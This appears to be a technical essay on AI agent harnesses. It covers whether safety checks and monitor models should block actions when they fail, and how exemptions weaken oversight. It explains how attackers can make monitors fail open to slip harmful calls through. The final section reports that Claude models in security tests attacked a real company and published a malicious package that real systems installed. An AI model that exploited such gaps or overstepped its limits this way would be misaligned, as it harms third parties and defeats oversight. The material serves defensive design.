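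Only 26 of the 492 scored call sites, or 5.3 per cent, met their whole expected contract, and the median call site met a third of it. This was despite the code checking something both before and after the call at 82 per cent of the call sites.

The 5.3 per cent figure is low partly because a call site fails if it misses a single constraint. A call site with four constraints and an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one would meet all four only 41 per cent of the time. The share of unmet constraints, 63 per cent, isn't affected by this and is still high. But it depends on the expected contracts being reasonable, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints.

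After a reply arrives, the programs mostly tidy it up or recover from errors, which helps to explain the shortfall. Of the implemented constraints, 479 are error handling and retries, while only 114 check that a value is on a list or within a range. Code written to keep a program running often supplies a default when a reply is missing or invalid. Weng and colleagues found this fail-open handling in 146 of 1,697 gaps between the contracts, at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems. It made up 57 of the 130 cases in which the code permitted exactly what the expected contract forbade.

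Most of it seems harmless, though. The study's label covers any program that takes a default, or passes a failure on as a normal result, when it should have rejected the reply. One harmless example is JARVIS, an assistant that makes no tool call if the model's reply lacks a "yes".

Weng and colleagues also found that only 23 of the 146 gaps were technically exploitable, meaning that a bad value, from an attacker's text or the model's own mistake, could reach code that acts on it. Enforcing the missing constraint would have narrowed the path from the bad reply to its effect in one of these 23 cases and broken it in none. By contrast, where a program ran an action without checking that it was among those on offer, enforcing the constraint would have broken or narrowed the path in 23 of 26 exploitable cases. A developer worried mainly about attacks should probably fix that kind of gap first.

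These numbers are limited evidence about monitors. The model classified or scored something to steer the program at only 50 of the call sites, so most of the 146 gaps probably lie outside any oversight check. The screening also excluded gaps that need a non-default configuration, which rules out safety checks that users have to switch on. Finally, it considered only bad replies, so it did not cover cases where an agent's harmful call goes unchecked because the monitor model is unreachable.

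### An error that turns into an approval

Weng and colleagues' clearest example of a fail-open safety check is an optional policy enforcer in Gemini CLI. Before a tool call runs, the enforcer has a model judge it against a security policy and answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply parses, the enforcer returns the model's verdict. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or doesn't parse, the enforcer returns ALLOW. Five of its six return paths allow the call.

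Gemini CLI has two later guards that could have caught these failures. Both block the call if a checker throws an exception, an error that interrupts the program until other code handles it. But the enforcer handles its own errors and returns ALLOW, so the guards receive what looks like a normal verdict. An auditor who tested either guard alone by making a checker throw an exception would correctly conclude that the guard fails closed, even though the pipeline as a whole fails open.

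A repair would keep "no verdict" separate from "allow" all the way to the guards:

| What happens in the enforcer | Result in the study | Repaired result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply parses and contains one of the three verdicts | That verdict | That verdict |
| Reply is empty | ALLOW | Exception: no verdict, empty reply |
| Reply doesn't parse | ALLOW | Exception: no verdict, unreadable reply |
| Request to the model fails | ALLOW | Exception: no verdict, request failed |
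| Code takes any other return path | ALLOW | Exception: no verdict, cause unknown |

The existing guards would then block the call without changes to their code. Returning DENY would also block it, but the log would mix calls that the model judged harmful with calls it never judged. An operator who saw 300 denials in an hour couldn't tell an attack from an outage. Separate exceptions also let the operator treat some actions more leniently than others during an outage.

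Even then, when a tool has no policy, the enforcer would still have the model judge the call against an empty one, and an "allow" would mean very little. Returning "ask the user" would better reflect the lack of a policy. According to Google, Gemini CLI's policy rules treat that answer as a denial when no user is present, and the enforcer could do the same.

There is no public sign that Google has repaired the enforcer. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects the notes for versions from 0.52.0, released on 22 July 2026, to 0.64.0, released on 14 October, and no entry mentions such a change. The closest entries are a fix in 0.58.0 to how the policy for writing files declares its safety checkers, and one in 0.59.0 that makes workspace trust fail closed. Release notes usually give each change a single line, so they could include a repair under a different description.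 Anyone who uses the enforcer can check by blocking its access to its model in a test.

Fewer people are probably affected now. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, individual accounts lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026, while Standard and Enterprise subscribers kept theirs.

### Defaults in three products

Claude Code is not unusual in failing open. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes the same default in DefenseClaw, a security product that connects the hooks of several coding agents to a gateway, which decides whether each action may proceed. Mend's *Error handling* describes it in a library of guardrails, or checks, that developers add to their own applications. All three products let the operator choose otherwise:

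| Failure | Default | What the operator sees | Setting that blocks instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: hook fails | Action goes ahead | Usually a "hook error" notice | `onFailure: "block"` |
| DefenseClaw: gateway is unreachable | Action goes ahead | Warning in the error output | `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY=1` |
| DefenseClaw: gateway gives an unusable answer | Action goes ahead | Warning and an entry in a failure log | `guardrail.hook_fail_mode: closed` |
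| Mend: guardrail fails to run | Request continues | A flag in the result, if the application reads it | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |

In version 2.1.295 or later, Claude Code's `onFailure` setting can be set to "block", which stops a tool call if its hook can't start, exits with any code other than 0 or 2, times out, returns an HTTP error or prints invalid JSON (the format for decisions). If a script exits with code 0 and prints nothing, or a web service returns an empty success response, Claude Code still doesn't count this as a failure. It treats the hook as having no decision to report and applies the ordinary permission rules to the call.

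This can easily happen by accident, because a shell script normally exits with the code of its last command. If the policy check fails on line 3 and the script then uploads usage figures successfully on line 4, the script exits with 0, which hides the failure. The script has to return the check's exit code.

Some of Claude Code's hooks block by default when they fail. If a hook that runs before a model change times out, the change doesn't happen. If a callback written with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, times out, it blocks the tool call. If the hook that creates a worktree (a separate working copy of a repository) exits with any non-zero code, the worktree isn't created.

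Other hooks ignore `onFailure`, including those that run when an agent or helper agent stops, when a task finishes or when a teammate agent goes idle. Blocking at those points sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. The setting also has no effect on script hooks that run in the background. It is available only for hooks that run a script or contact a web service, so it doesn't cover Claude Code hooks that put a question directly to a model, even though these seem the natural way to add a monitor model. An operator who wants `onFailure` to apply has to call the monitor from a script or a web service.

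On Windows, the default response to a failed hook depends on whether Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style scripts, is installed. Without it, a failed hook on a tool call or permission request can block the action even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Installing Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, can make the same hook fail open. Two laptops with identical settings may therefore handle the same crash differently. Setting `onFailure` explicitly prevents this.

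DefenseClaw has separate settings for an unreachable gateway and for one that returns an unusable answer. Cisco reasons that a brief restart shouldn't disable a developer's tools, whereas a malformed answer probably means a misconfiguration that the operator should hear about. The distinction is sensible, but the same problem can fall under either setting. An overloaded server may return the HTTP status 503 ("service unavailable") or 429 ("too many requests"). DefenseClaw treats statuses in the 500s as an unreachable gateway and those in the 400s as an unusable answer.

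The names of Cisco's recommended configurations can also mislead. The "strict" one, for a production system with a single customer, blocks actions when a check gives an unusable answer but still lets them through when the gateway is down. Only the configuration for regulated systems with several customers blocks actions in both cases.

A third DefenseClaw setting, `DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE`, overrides the stored configuration's treatment of unusable answers for one shell session. Cisco recommends it only for short-term use, such as debugging. An auditor who reads only the configuration file will miss this override. The file can also contain the line `fail_mode: closed` on a system that fails open, because older fields such as `claude_code.fail_mode` default to "closed" but the hook scripts never read them.

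When DefenseClaw runs as a hook inside Claude Code, both products' defaults apply. If Claude Code can't start DefenseClaw's script, none of DefenseClaw's settings take effect, and the call goes ahead unless `onFailure` is "block".

Mend calls its default "fail-safe", although it lets the request continue. When a guardrail fails to run, the application receives a result with `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`. Mend reasons, correctly, that an execution error isn't a safety violation, but an application that reads only the second field can't distinguish a failed check from a clean pass. In the strict mode, which Mend calls "fail-secure", the library collects the results and then raises the first error. The application still has to stop the request. If its general error handler logs the error and continues, the strict mode fails open too.

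## Deciding whether a failed check should stop the agent

Whether an operator should change a product's fail-open default depends on the action the agent is about to take. Stopping the agent every time its monitor model is down wastes developers' time, but never stopping it will sooner or later let through a harmful action that the monitor would have caught.

### The decision rule

While a check is down, stopping a call is better than letting it proceed when

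p × H > c

Here p is the chance that the call is harmful, given that the check has failed. H is the loss if a harmful call goes ahead, and c is the loss if a harmless call is stopped.

Suppose a harmful library install would cost the company $50,000 (H), and a wrongly stopped install costs $2 of a developer's time (c). If one call in 100,000 is harmful, then p is 0.00001 and p × H is $0.50, so the agent should proceed. If p is 0.001, then p × H is $50 and the agent should stop. The expected costs of proceeding and stopping are equal at p = c ÷ H = 0.00004, or one harmful call in 25,000.

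Nobody can estimate p precisely enough to distinguish one in 20,000 from one in 30,000, but a rough estimate is often enough because many actions are far from the break-even point. If a developer reviews every edit before it leaves the agent's working copy, a bad edit might cost $100, so proceeding is better unless more than one edit in 50 is harmful. If a bad release to the live service could cost $1 million, the break-even point is one in 500,000, and few operators could honestly claim that their rate of bad releases is lower than that.

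If the permission rules and the policy script are still running, p is the chance of harm among calls that have already passed them. If a stopped call will run once the monitor model is back and approves it, stopping prevents only the harm that the monitor model would have caught. For a monitor that catches 60 per cent of harmful calls, the left side of the rule then becomes 0.6 × p × H.

### Failures that someone causes

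The value of p should be the chance that a call is harmful given that the monitor model failed on it, which can be much higher than the overall rate of harmful calls. Suppose one call in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor fails on one harmless call in 1,000 but on one harmful call in ten, because some of the people behind harmful calls can make it fail. Out of 100 million calls, 1,000 are harmful. The monitor fails on 100 of those and on about 100,000 harmless calls, so p is 100 in 100,100, or about 0.001. This is 100 times the overall rate, and it changes the decision on the library install from proceeding to stopping.

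Even without an attacker, checks can fail more often on harmful actions than on harmless ones. A very long command, for example, is more likely to exceed the monitor's time limit and probably more likely to contain a mistake.

The choice itself affects p. If people know that a harness fails open, anyone who wants a harmful call to go through has a reason to make the check fail. Failing closed removes that reason, but gives anyone who wants to halt the agent an easy way to do it.

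### Revoked certificates in web browsers

Browser makers have argued about this problem for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which ties an encryption key to the site's name. If someone steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, and browsers should then reject it. For a long time, browsers checked for revocations by asking the authority's server through a system called OCSP. If no answer came, a browser could reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

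Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, wrote in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that every browser soft-failed. Browsers had good reasons to do so. Connections to the authorities' servers sometimes failed at random. Hotel Wi-Fi often required a login on a secure page while blocking the server that could confirm the page's certificate. If browsers had hard-failed, an attacker could have taken down many websites by flooding one authority's server with traffic.

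But an attacker must intercept a victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and anyone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They can work 99 per cent of the time and still be worthless, because the attacker chooses when they fail.

Some people in the industry disagreed, including Kirk Hall, who wanted browsers to turn revocation checks back on and keep soft-fail. Hall argued that users would be much safer if 90 per cent of queries could return "revoked", even if the other 10 per cent got no timely reply. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied with the seat-belt comparison. Hall's argument would be right if queries went unanswered at the same rate during attacks as during ordinary visits, but an attacker who controls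 the connection can push that rate close to 100 per cent.

Langley did accept soft-fail for signed programs. Someone can email a malicious program without controlling the recipient's network, so even a soft-fail check forces the attacker to gain that control first. Similarly, when the coding agent makes an honest mistake, nobody is trying to disable the monitor model, so a monitor that fails open still catches most of the mistakes it would otherwise catch. It offers much less protection against someone who can influence both the agent's actions and the monitor's input.

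Browsers have since avoided much of this problem by keeping the revocation data on the user's machine. Chrome began sending its users a list of revoked certificates, so an attacker had to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. Mozilla's *CRLite* estimates that this list covers about 1 per cent of all revocations. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the public certificate logs. It updates the record every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kB a day. As Firefox moved 80 per cent of its checks to the new system, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

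In *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, Mozilla says it aims for revocation to hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible". Local data makes this easier because a missing reply no longer disrupts a visit. The live servers are also disappearing. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt has turned off its own, mainly because each query revealed which site a person was visiting (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

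A local copy can be out of date. Firefox, for example, may accept a certificate for half a day after its revocation. A local copy is probably still worth using for the coding agent's library list. The policy script can read the copy and refuse to install anything if the copy is more than a day old. But the harness can't download a monitor model's verdict in advance, because the verdict depends on the particular call and transcript.

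### What it costs to stop

Each fail-closed check increases the number of harmless calls that the harness stops. If a call needs answers from three checks that fail independently and are each available 99.9 per cent of the time, all three are available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 calls a day, the harness stops about 300 because at least one check is unavailable.

At $2 each, those stops cost $600 a day. Letting the same 300 calls proceed would cost an average of $150 a day if p is 0.00001, and $15,000 if p is 0.001. If the three checks share a server and always fail together, only about 100 calls a day are stopped. But a fail-open harness would then run those 100 calls with no checks, whereas when the checks fail independently, the other two usually still work.

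The daily average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. An availability of 99.9 per cent allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, which could be spread over many outages of a few seconds or take up one whole working day. A developer can easily find something else to do for five minutes, but a whole day without the agent costs more than $2 per stopped call.

After a day like that, someone may well switch the check off to get people working again and then forget to switch it back on. One day without the check leaves as many calls unevaluated as 1,000 days of failing open at 99.9 per cent availability. Even if calls are 100 times as likely to be harmful while the check is failing, one day without it leaves as many harmful calls unevaluated as ten days of failing open. An operator with an unreliable check should therefore make it more reliable before setting it to stop the agent when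 it fails.

Some complaints about strict checks aren't about failures, though. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares each tool call with a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program refuses a call if the information the policy needs is missing or malformed. In one experiment, it let agents read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything.

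During harmless tasks in six of the seven areas tested, LeanGuard stopped 15,291 calls. Of these, 61.7 per cent lacked authority or approval. Another 2,310 had effects that LeanGuard couldn't determine, and only 77 involved a fault in the software connecting it to the application. Across all seven areas, agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without it. A fail-closed error was the first problem in only 103 of these. In 1,802, the first problem was a refused patient registration or a change that nobody had authorised, so making LeanGuard fail open would not have removed it.

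The experiment did not measure how often a remote check goes down. It also understates how much stopping on a failed check would disrupt an agent that works mainly through a command line. Including the attack runs, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effect, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands. A coding agent uses such commands constantly, so its operators would need either a better way to predict their effects or an isolated environment where the effects matter less.

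### A check that blocks its own repair

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines called a cluster, lets operators choose what happens when a check fails. The checks are run by admission webhooks, services that Kubernetes calls before it accepts a change to the cluster. If a webhook fails, Kubernetes rejects the change when the `failurePolicy` setting is `Fail` and allows it when the setting is `Ignore`. The default is `Fail`, according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*. A webhook has 10 seconds to respond by default, and SUSE's *Policy evaluation timeout protection* gives the permitted range as 1 to 30 seconds. Some products choose differently for their own webhooks. KEDA used `Ignore` in version 2.13, according to its *Admission Webhooks*.

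The UK Ministry of Justice's *All users unable create new ingress rules* (2020) describes an outage in which `Fail` made Kubernetes refuse every request to create an ingress, a rule that routes outside traffic to a service, for more than three hours. The ministry had enabled a webhook to validate these rules, and then a new copy of the program behind it failed to start because of a resource limit at the cloud provider. The ministry's engineers concluded that they had created a single point of failure.

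A failed check that blocks the agent causes more trouble when the repair has to pass through that same check. Suppose two webhooks each check the programs that run the other. If both are down at once, neither can restart, because each needs the other's approval. The same thing happens if a webhook relies on a networking component and also has to approve changes to it. Kubernetes also describes a working webhook that rejects its own replacement. The webhook admits only programs with a certain label, which its own program lacks, so it can't move to another machine when its current one becomes unhealthy.

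Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes how a misconfigured policy webhook brought down a development cluster during an upgrade. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells the incident and recommends `Ignore` unless the operator can prove that the webhook is more available than whatever it guards. It concludes that "Most policy checks should fail open". This is sensible for rules about labels or the number of copies of a program. But the test compares only availability and leaves out H. If a webhook prevents programs from taking control of the machine they run on, going a few hours without new deployments may be better than allowing deployments without the check.

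Kubernetes solves the repair problem by exempting the webhook's own area of the cluster from its checks, and this exemption needs its own limits. A check can also remove itself. According to *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, the policy engine Kyverno commonly uses `Fail` for security policies, but it unregisters its webhook when its last copy is removed from the cluster. This avoids a deadlock after an orderly shutdown, but it also means that `Fail` doesn't guarantee a check on every change.

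The coding agent could have the same problem. If the on-call engineer asks it to restart the monitor model's server, a fail-closed harness sends the restart command to the monitor model, gets no response and blocks the command. People need a way to restart the server without going through the agent, perhaps with an emergency override account, and they should test it before an outage.

### Retries and backup checks

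The simplest alternative to stopping the agent or letting it proceed is to run the check again. If the monitor model handles 100,000 calls a day and fails at random on one in 1,000, a single retry cuts the failures from 100 a day to about one every ten days. Retrying doesn't help when a server stays down or an input makes the monitor fail every time. If the monitor keeps failing on one call but works on the calls around it, the harness should treat that call as more suspicious and stop it.

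*PolicyGuard*, which screens coding agents' prompts for confidential data, blocks a prompt if its model has not answered within 10 seconds. The model answered half of all requests within 0.67 seconds and 95 per cent within 2.4 seconds. The 10-second limit could therefore fit two attempts of four seconds each, and each attempt would allow more time than 95 per cent of requests needed.

Parsing the reply a second time with a more tolerant method can also help. In a test of 927 prompts, the software used such a method to recover decisions from 93 replies that were not in the required format. A strict fail-closed rule would otherwise have blocked all 93 prompts because of the replies' formatting. The tolerant method must still require one of the permitted verdicts, or it will treat a refusal as an approval, as STORM did.

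Repeating a check is safe, but repeating an action isn't always safe. For example, if a payment tool times out, the payment may already have gone through. LeanGuard records each call before it runs and doesn't automatically retry a call whose outcome is unknown.

When retries fail, the harness can use a simpler backup check. For example, the check might allow installs only from a short list of libraries that developers use every week. Suppose p is 0.001 and the backup catches 90 per cent of harmful calls. For calls that pass it, p falls to about 0.0001 and p × H falls to $5, which still exceeds the $2 cost of stopping. Proceeding would be the better choice only if the backup caught more than 96 per cent of harmful calls.

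A backup model also needs its own test. Given the same written policy, PolicyGuard's main model stopped 96.5 per cent of sensitive prompts, while three possible substitutes stopped 89.7, 86.4 and 64.1 per cent. All four ran on the same cloud service, Amazon Bedrock, so an outage there could disable both the main check and its backup.

### Safe states and queues

A safe state lets the agent keep doing some of its work. For a robot, it could consist of the emergency actions in *AuthGuard-R*, such as releasing a dangerous force or calling for human help, each allowed only under specified conditions.

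Those conditions are easy to forget. In an early test, the robot was supposed to return to its base only if its battery was low, but the policy omitted that condition. The gate therefore accepted an unnecessary return to base, and rejected the same action once the researchers had added the condition. An attacker might also want the robot to stop, even if stopping is physically harmless, and could try to cause this with false warnings.

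In its safe state, the coding agent could read files and edit its working copy to prepare a change for a developer to review later. The harness should let the agent run tests only in an isolated environment, because a test can run any code.

Other calls can wait in a queue until the check is working again. An agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, so the queue will hold only a call or two for each running task. The check should evaluate each call as it leaves the queue, using current information, since the files or records involved may have changed. Releasing calls gradually also helps, because a monitor model that has just restarted may fail again under a sudden load.

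The system should tell the agent why its call didn't run. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare notice that a call had not run with one that named the rule and gave a hint about what to do. With the fuller notice, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 across five models. During an outage, the system should tell the agent that the check is unavailable and that trying another route won't help. Otherwise the agent may keep rewording a call that had nothing wrong with it.

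Stopping a half-finished operation can cost far more than $2. If halting the customer database move halfway would cost $10,000 and a harmful step would cost $50,000, the harness should stop only if p is above 0.2. It is better to avoid this choice by having the checks evaluate the whole move before it starts and approve a fixed procedure for finishing it and another for undoing it. If the monitor model then goes down, the agent may follow either procedure but can't add steps.

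### Approvals that nobody answers

A human reviewer who doesn't reply also counts as a failed check. The case for stopping is usually stronger here than for a failed monitor model, because something has already marked the call as risky. Suppose one in 100 of the calls the harness holds for review is harmful. With H at $50,000, the expected harm, p × H, is $500 per call. A rule that releases calls after 24 hours without a reply would be worthwhile only if stopping a harmless call cost more than $500.

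The request should therefore expire as a refusal, with a notice to the agent and the person who set the task. Before it expires, the harness can pass it to a second reviewer. According to *AuthGuard-R*, supervisors' response times will probably cause more delay than the computation. Its scheme allows designs in which any sufficiently large subset of a group can approve a high-risk action. If each supervisor has an independent 90 per cent chance of answering in time, requiring any two of three supervisors instead of both of two raises the chance of getting enough answers from 81 to 97 per cent.

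Approvals should also expire. Someone who approves a command at five o'clock may be looking at a request from nine that morning, and the command's effect may have changed since then. In the LeanGuard experiment, the policy required a confirmation no more than ten minutes old for sensitive changes, and each confirmation could be used only once, for one exact action. This prevents a late approval from triggering an outdated command, but it also means that reviewers have to be available while the agent is working. If nobody is on duty overnight, it is better to schedule risky tasks for the morning.

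AuthGuard-R would also let a supervisor approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission. Reviewers would then receive fewer requests, which makes them more likely to read each one.

### The delay before a later review

Some monitors review actions after they happen, which avoids slowing the agent down. But if such a monitor runs ten minutes behind, the coding agent makes about 700 more calls after a harmful one before anyone learns of it.

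How much this matters depends on what people can undo. Suppose a harmful change to the repository would cost $50,000 if nobody noticed it, but only $5,000 if someone reversed it within the hour. A review that reliably catches such changes in time cuts H by 90 per cent. Review reduces the harm far less when an agent sends confidential data to an outside address, because the recipient already has it. Irreversible actions need a blocking check, even if a good monitor will review them later.

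Because a late review doesn't block anyone's work, the delay can grow from ten minutes to a weekend before anyone notices. An operator can prevent this by setting a maximum age for unreviewed actions. For example, if the oldest one has waited more than 30 minutes, the harness puts the agent into its safe state until the monitor catches up. The right limit depends on how quickly damage becomes permanent, so it should be shorter for code deployed every hour than for code deployed every month.

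Applied to the coding agent, with one row for robots, these considerations lead to the following starting points. An operator with better estimates of p, H and c should adjust them:

| Action | What to do when its check gives no valid answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files in the repository | Proceed and log for later review, with the network closed | Little can go wrong if the data can't leave |
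| Edit files in a working copy | Proceed, but require review before merging | A developer can discard the edit |
| Run tests or shell commands | Proceed only in an isolated environment, otherwise queue | Their effects are hard to predict |
| Install a library | Retry, then queue, unless a tested backup check is good enough | A harmful library can run code immediately |
| Start a helper agent | Queue | The helper would make more unchecked calls |
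| Send data outside the company | Stop | Nobody can undo a leak |
| Start changing customer records | Stop | Errors may spread before anyone restores the data |
| Continue a half-finished database move | Finish or undo it by a procedure approved beforehand | Stopping halfway can cause damage |
| Release code to the live service | Stop and hand over to a person | A bad release affects every customer |
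| Carry out a call awaiting human approval | Try a second reviewer, then refuse when the request expires | Another check has already flagged the call |
| Restart the failed check | Have a person do it without using the agent | The failed check would block the repair |
| Move a robot | Allow only emergency actions approved beforehand | Both moving and standing still can be dangerous |

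## Granting, limiting and withdrawing trusted exemptions

Even a monitor model that never goes down misses every exempted call. On the hypothetical day described earlier, the monitor timed out on 100 of the coding agent's calls and skipped 24,500 because of a single exemption for read-only commands. Operators must decide quickly what to do during an outage, but they can take their time examining an exemption before granting it.

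### Why operators grant them

Suppose the monitor model takes two seconds and costs one cent per call. Exempting 40,000 of the coding agent's 100,000 daily calls would save $400 and about 22 hours of waiting each day, spread across its tasks.

Reducing false alarms can be a better reason to grant an exemption, because it can improve oversight of the calls that aren't exempt. The monitor model holds 260 calls a day for reviewers who can decide on only 200. If 100 of the held calls come from the test runner and are always harmless, exempting it cuts the queue to 160, which the reviewers have time to read properly.

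Some exemptions protect privacy. For example, a hospital may refuse to send patient records to a monitor model that another company runs. Other exemptions allow legitimate specialist work that looks much like the activity a monitor should block, such as a security team attacking its own company's systems to find weaknesses.

Each exemption trusts something, and the trust depends on an assumption that can stop being true:

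| What the operator trusts | Assumption | How it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| A command or tool | Its name shows what it will do | Its arguments, files or version change |
| A user or customer | The person and their purpose are the same as at vetting | Someone steals the account, or staff change |
| Another component's output | The component has already checked for the relevant danger | It stops checking, or it only ever checked for something else |
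| An environment | Nothing inside can reach anything valuable | Someone opens a connection or adds an access key |
| A period of time | Somebody will end the exemption | Everybody forgets |

### The effect on detection

Suppose the monitor model catches 95 per cent of harmful calls, and a developer proposes an allowlist entry that would exempt 40 per cent of all calls. If harmful calls are spread evenly, 60 per cent of them still reach the monitor, so detection falls to 0.95 × 0.60 = 57 per cent. If they all lie in the exempt part, detection falls to zero. In general,

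detection = d × (1 − s)

Here d is the share of harmful calls that the monitor catches among those it receives, and s is the share of all harmful calls that are exempt. The 40 per cent figure determines how much money and time the entry saves, but it isn't in the formula because the loss of detection depends on s.

The loss can outweigh the saving even when s is small. If the agent makes one harmful call a day and the average loss is $50,000, the exemption costs 0.95 × s × $50,000 a day. This is more than the $400 saved if s is above about 0.8 per cent, or one harmful call in 120. Counting the 22 hours of waiting would raise the threshold somewhat.

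Measuring s is hard. The operator could send a random 1 per cent of exempt calls to the monitor afterwards, which is 400 calls a day. But if one exempt call in 100,000 is harmful, the sample will include a harmful call only about once every 250 days. Sampling can reveal a tool that constantly goes wrong, but it can't rule out rare harm. The operator therefore has to estimate s mainly from what the exempt calls can do, such as whether they can write files, run code or use the network.

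The value of s can also rise after the operator grants the exemption. Anyone who knows about the entry and wants a harmful call to go through will try to make the call match it. An agent with no bad intent will also end up using the exempt route if it tries several ways to finish a task and the monitor blocks all the others.

A lighter check on the exempt calls reduces the loss in detection. If it catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones, overall detection rises from 57 to 81 per cent when harm is spread evenly across all calls, and from zero to 60 per cent in the worst case, when every harmful call is exempt.

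### Trusting a command or program

Security teams have long kept lists of the programs a computer may run. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for NIST, compares ways to recognise a listed program. A filename is weak evidence because an attacker can give a malicious file a trusted name. A file's folder is also weak evidence unless only administrators can add or change files there. A rule that accepts anything with a publisher's digital signature keeps working after updates, but it also accepts old versions with known flaws.

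A cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies one exact file. It stops matching when the file changes, so someone has to add a new hash after each update. Someone also has to remove the hashes of vulnerable versions. Sedgewick and colleagues found that combining signatures and hashes was generally the most accurate option, but warned that maintaining the combination can be a significant burden.

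Allowlists for agents often match the text of a command, which is closer to matching a filename than a hash. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the example of `devbox run`, which runs another command inside a development environment. The rule `Bash(devbox run *)` approves whatever follows "run", including a command that deletes files, while `Bash(devbox run npm test)` approves only that command. Anthropic also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", because the same request can take many forms.

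An exemption for read-only commands can need exceptions of its own. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including `find`, which searches for files but also has an option to delete what it finds. In the mode where a person approves actions, Claude Code therefore asks first if a wildcard in the command could expand into such an option.

An exact match on a command's text still leaves a gap, because the command's effect can change while its text stays the same. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as its tests, and the coding agent can edit that file.

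Antivirus exclusions, which tell a scanner to skip certain files or programs, have similar problems. Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions* advises against excluding temporary folders, where malicious files can end up. It also lists programs that operators generally shouldn't exclude even if they trust them. On Linux and macOS these include `bash`, `python` and `java`, which are among the programs a coding agent is most likely to use. Microsoft says that excluding a program in its macOS product also excludes every file the program opens, so excluding Python would cover far more than Python itself.

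Microsoft also recommends separate exclusion lists for different kinds of server. An exemption that the coding agent needs on the build machine shouldn't also apply on a machine that holds customer data.

An operator can compile an allowlist by scanning a clean machine and listing everything on it, which is one method that Sedgewick and colleagues describe. If people have already used the machine, the operator risks approving malware that is on it. An allowlist drafted from the agent's past commands has the same weakness, because anything the agent was already doing wrong goes on the list.

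### Trusted programs that act for someone else

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

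The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct, but "it became wrong when we added home files license". To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

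The coding agent's database tool could cause the same problem if it logs in with its own powerful account. A developer who can't change customer records could ask the agent to change them, and the tool would make the change using its own account's permissions. Text on a web page that the agent reads could prompt the same request. If the harness exempts the tool's calls because people trust the tool, nothing checks where the request came from.

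Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file eventually required 14 logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only there. For the database tool, a similar fix is to run each query with the permissions of the developer who set the task.

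Other exemptions let one program approve others. Many allowlisting products let an administrator designate a "trusted updater", such as the software that installs patches. Any file it adds or changes then joins the allowlist automatically. This removes most of the work of maintaining the list, but Sedgewick and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the updater can approve their own programs. They also warn that patched software may not run if nobody has designated its updater as trusted.

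### Trusting an environment to be isolated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with released versions, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

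Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its July report on the first three incidents, that leaving out the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". These evaluations were not appropriately contained, because a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

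In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered none of them until July. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of the July report had not noticed the incidents either.

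The exemption depended on one fact, that the network had no internet access, and nobody was verifying it. The network did have access, so the prompt was false too. A model that has been told there is no internet has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic attributed most of the models' behaviour to this. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

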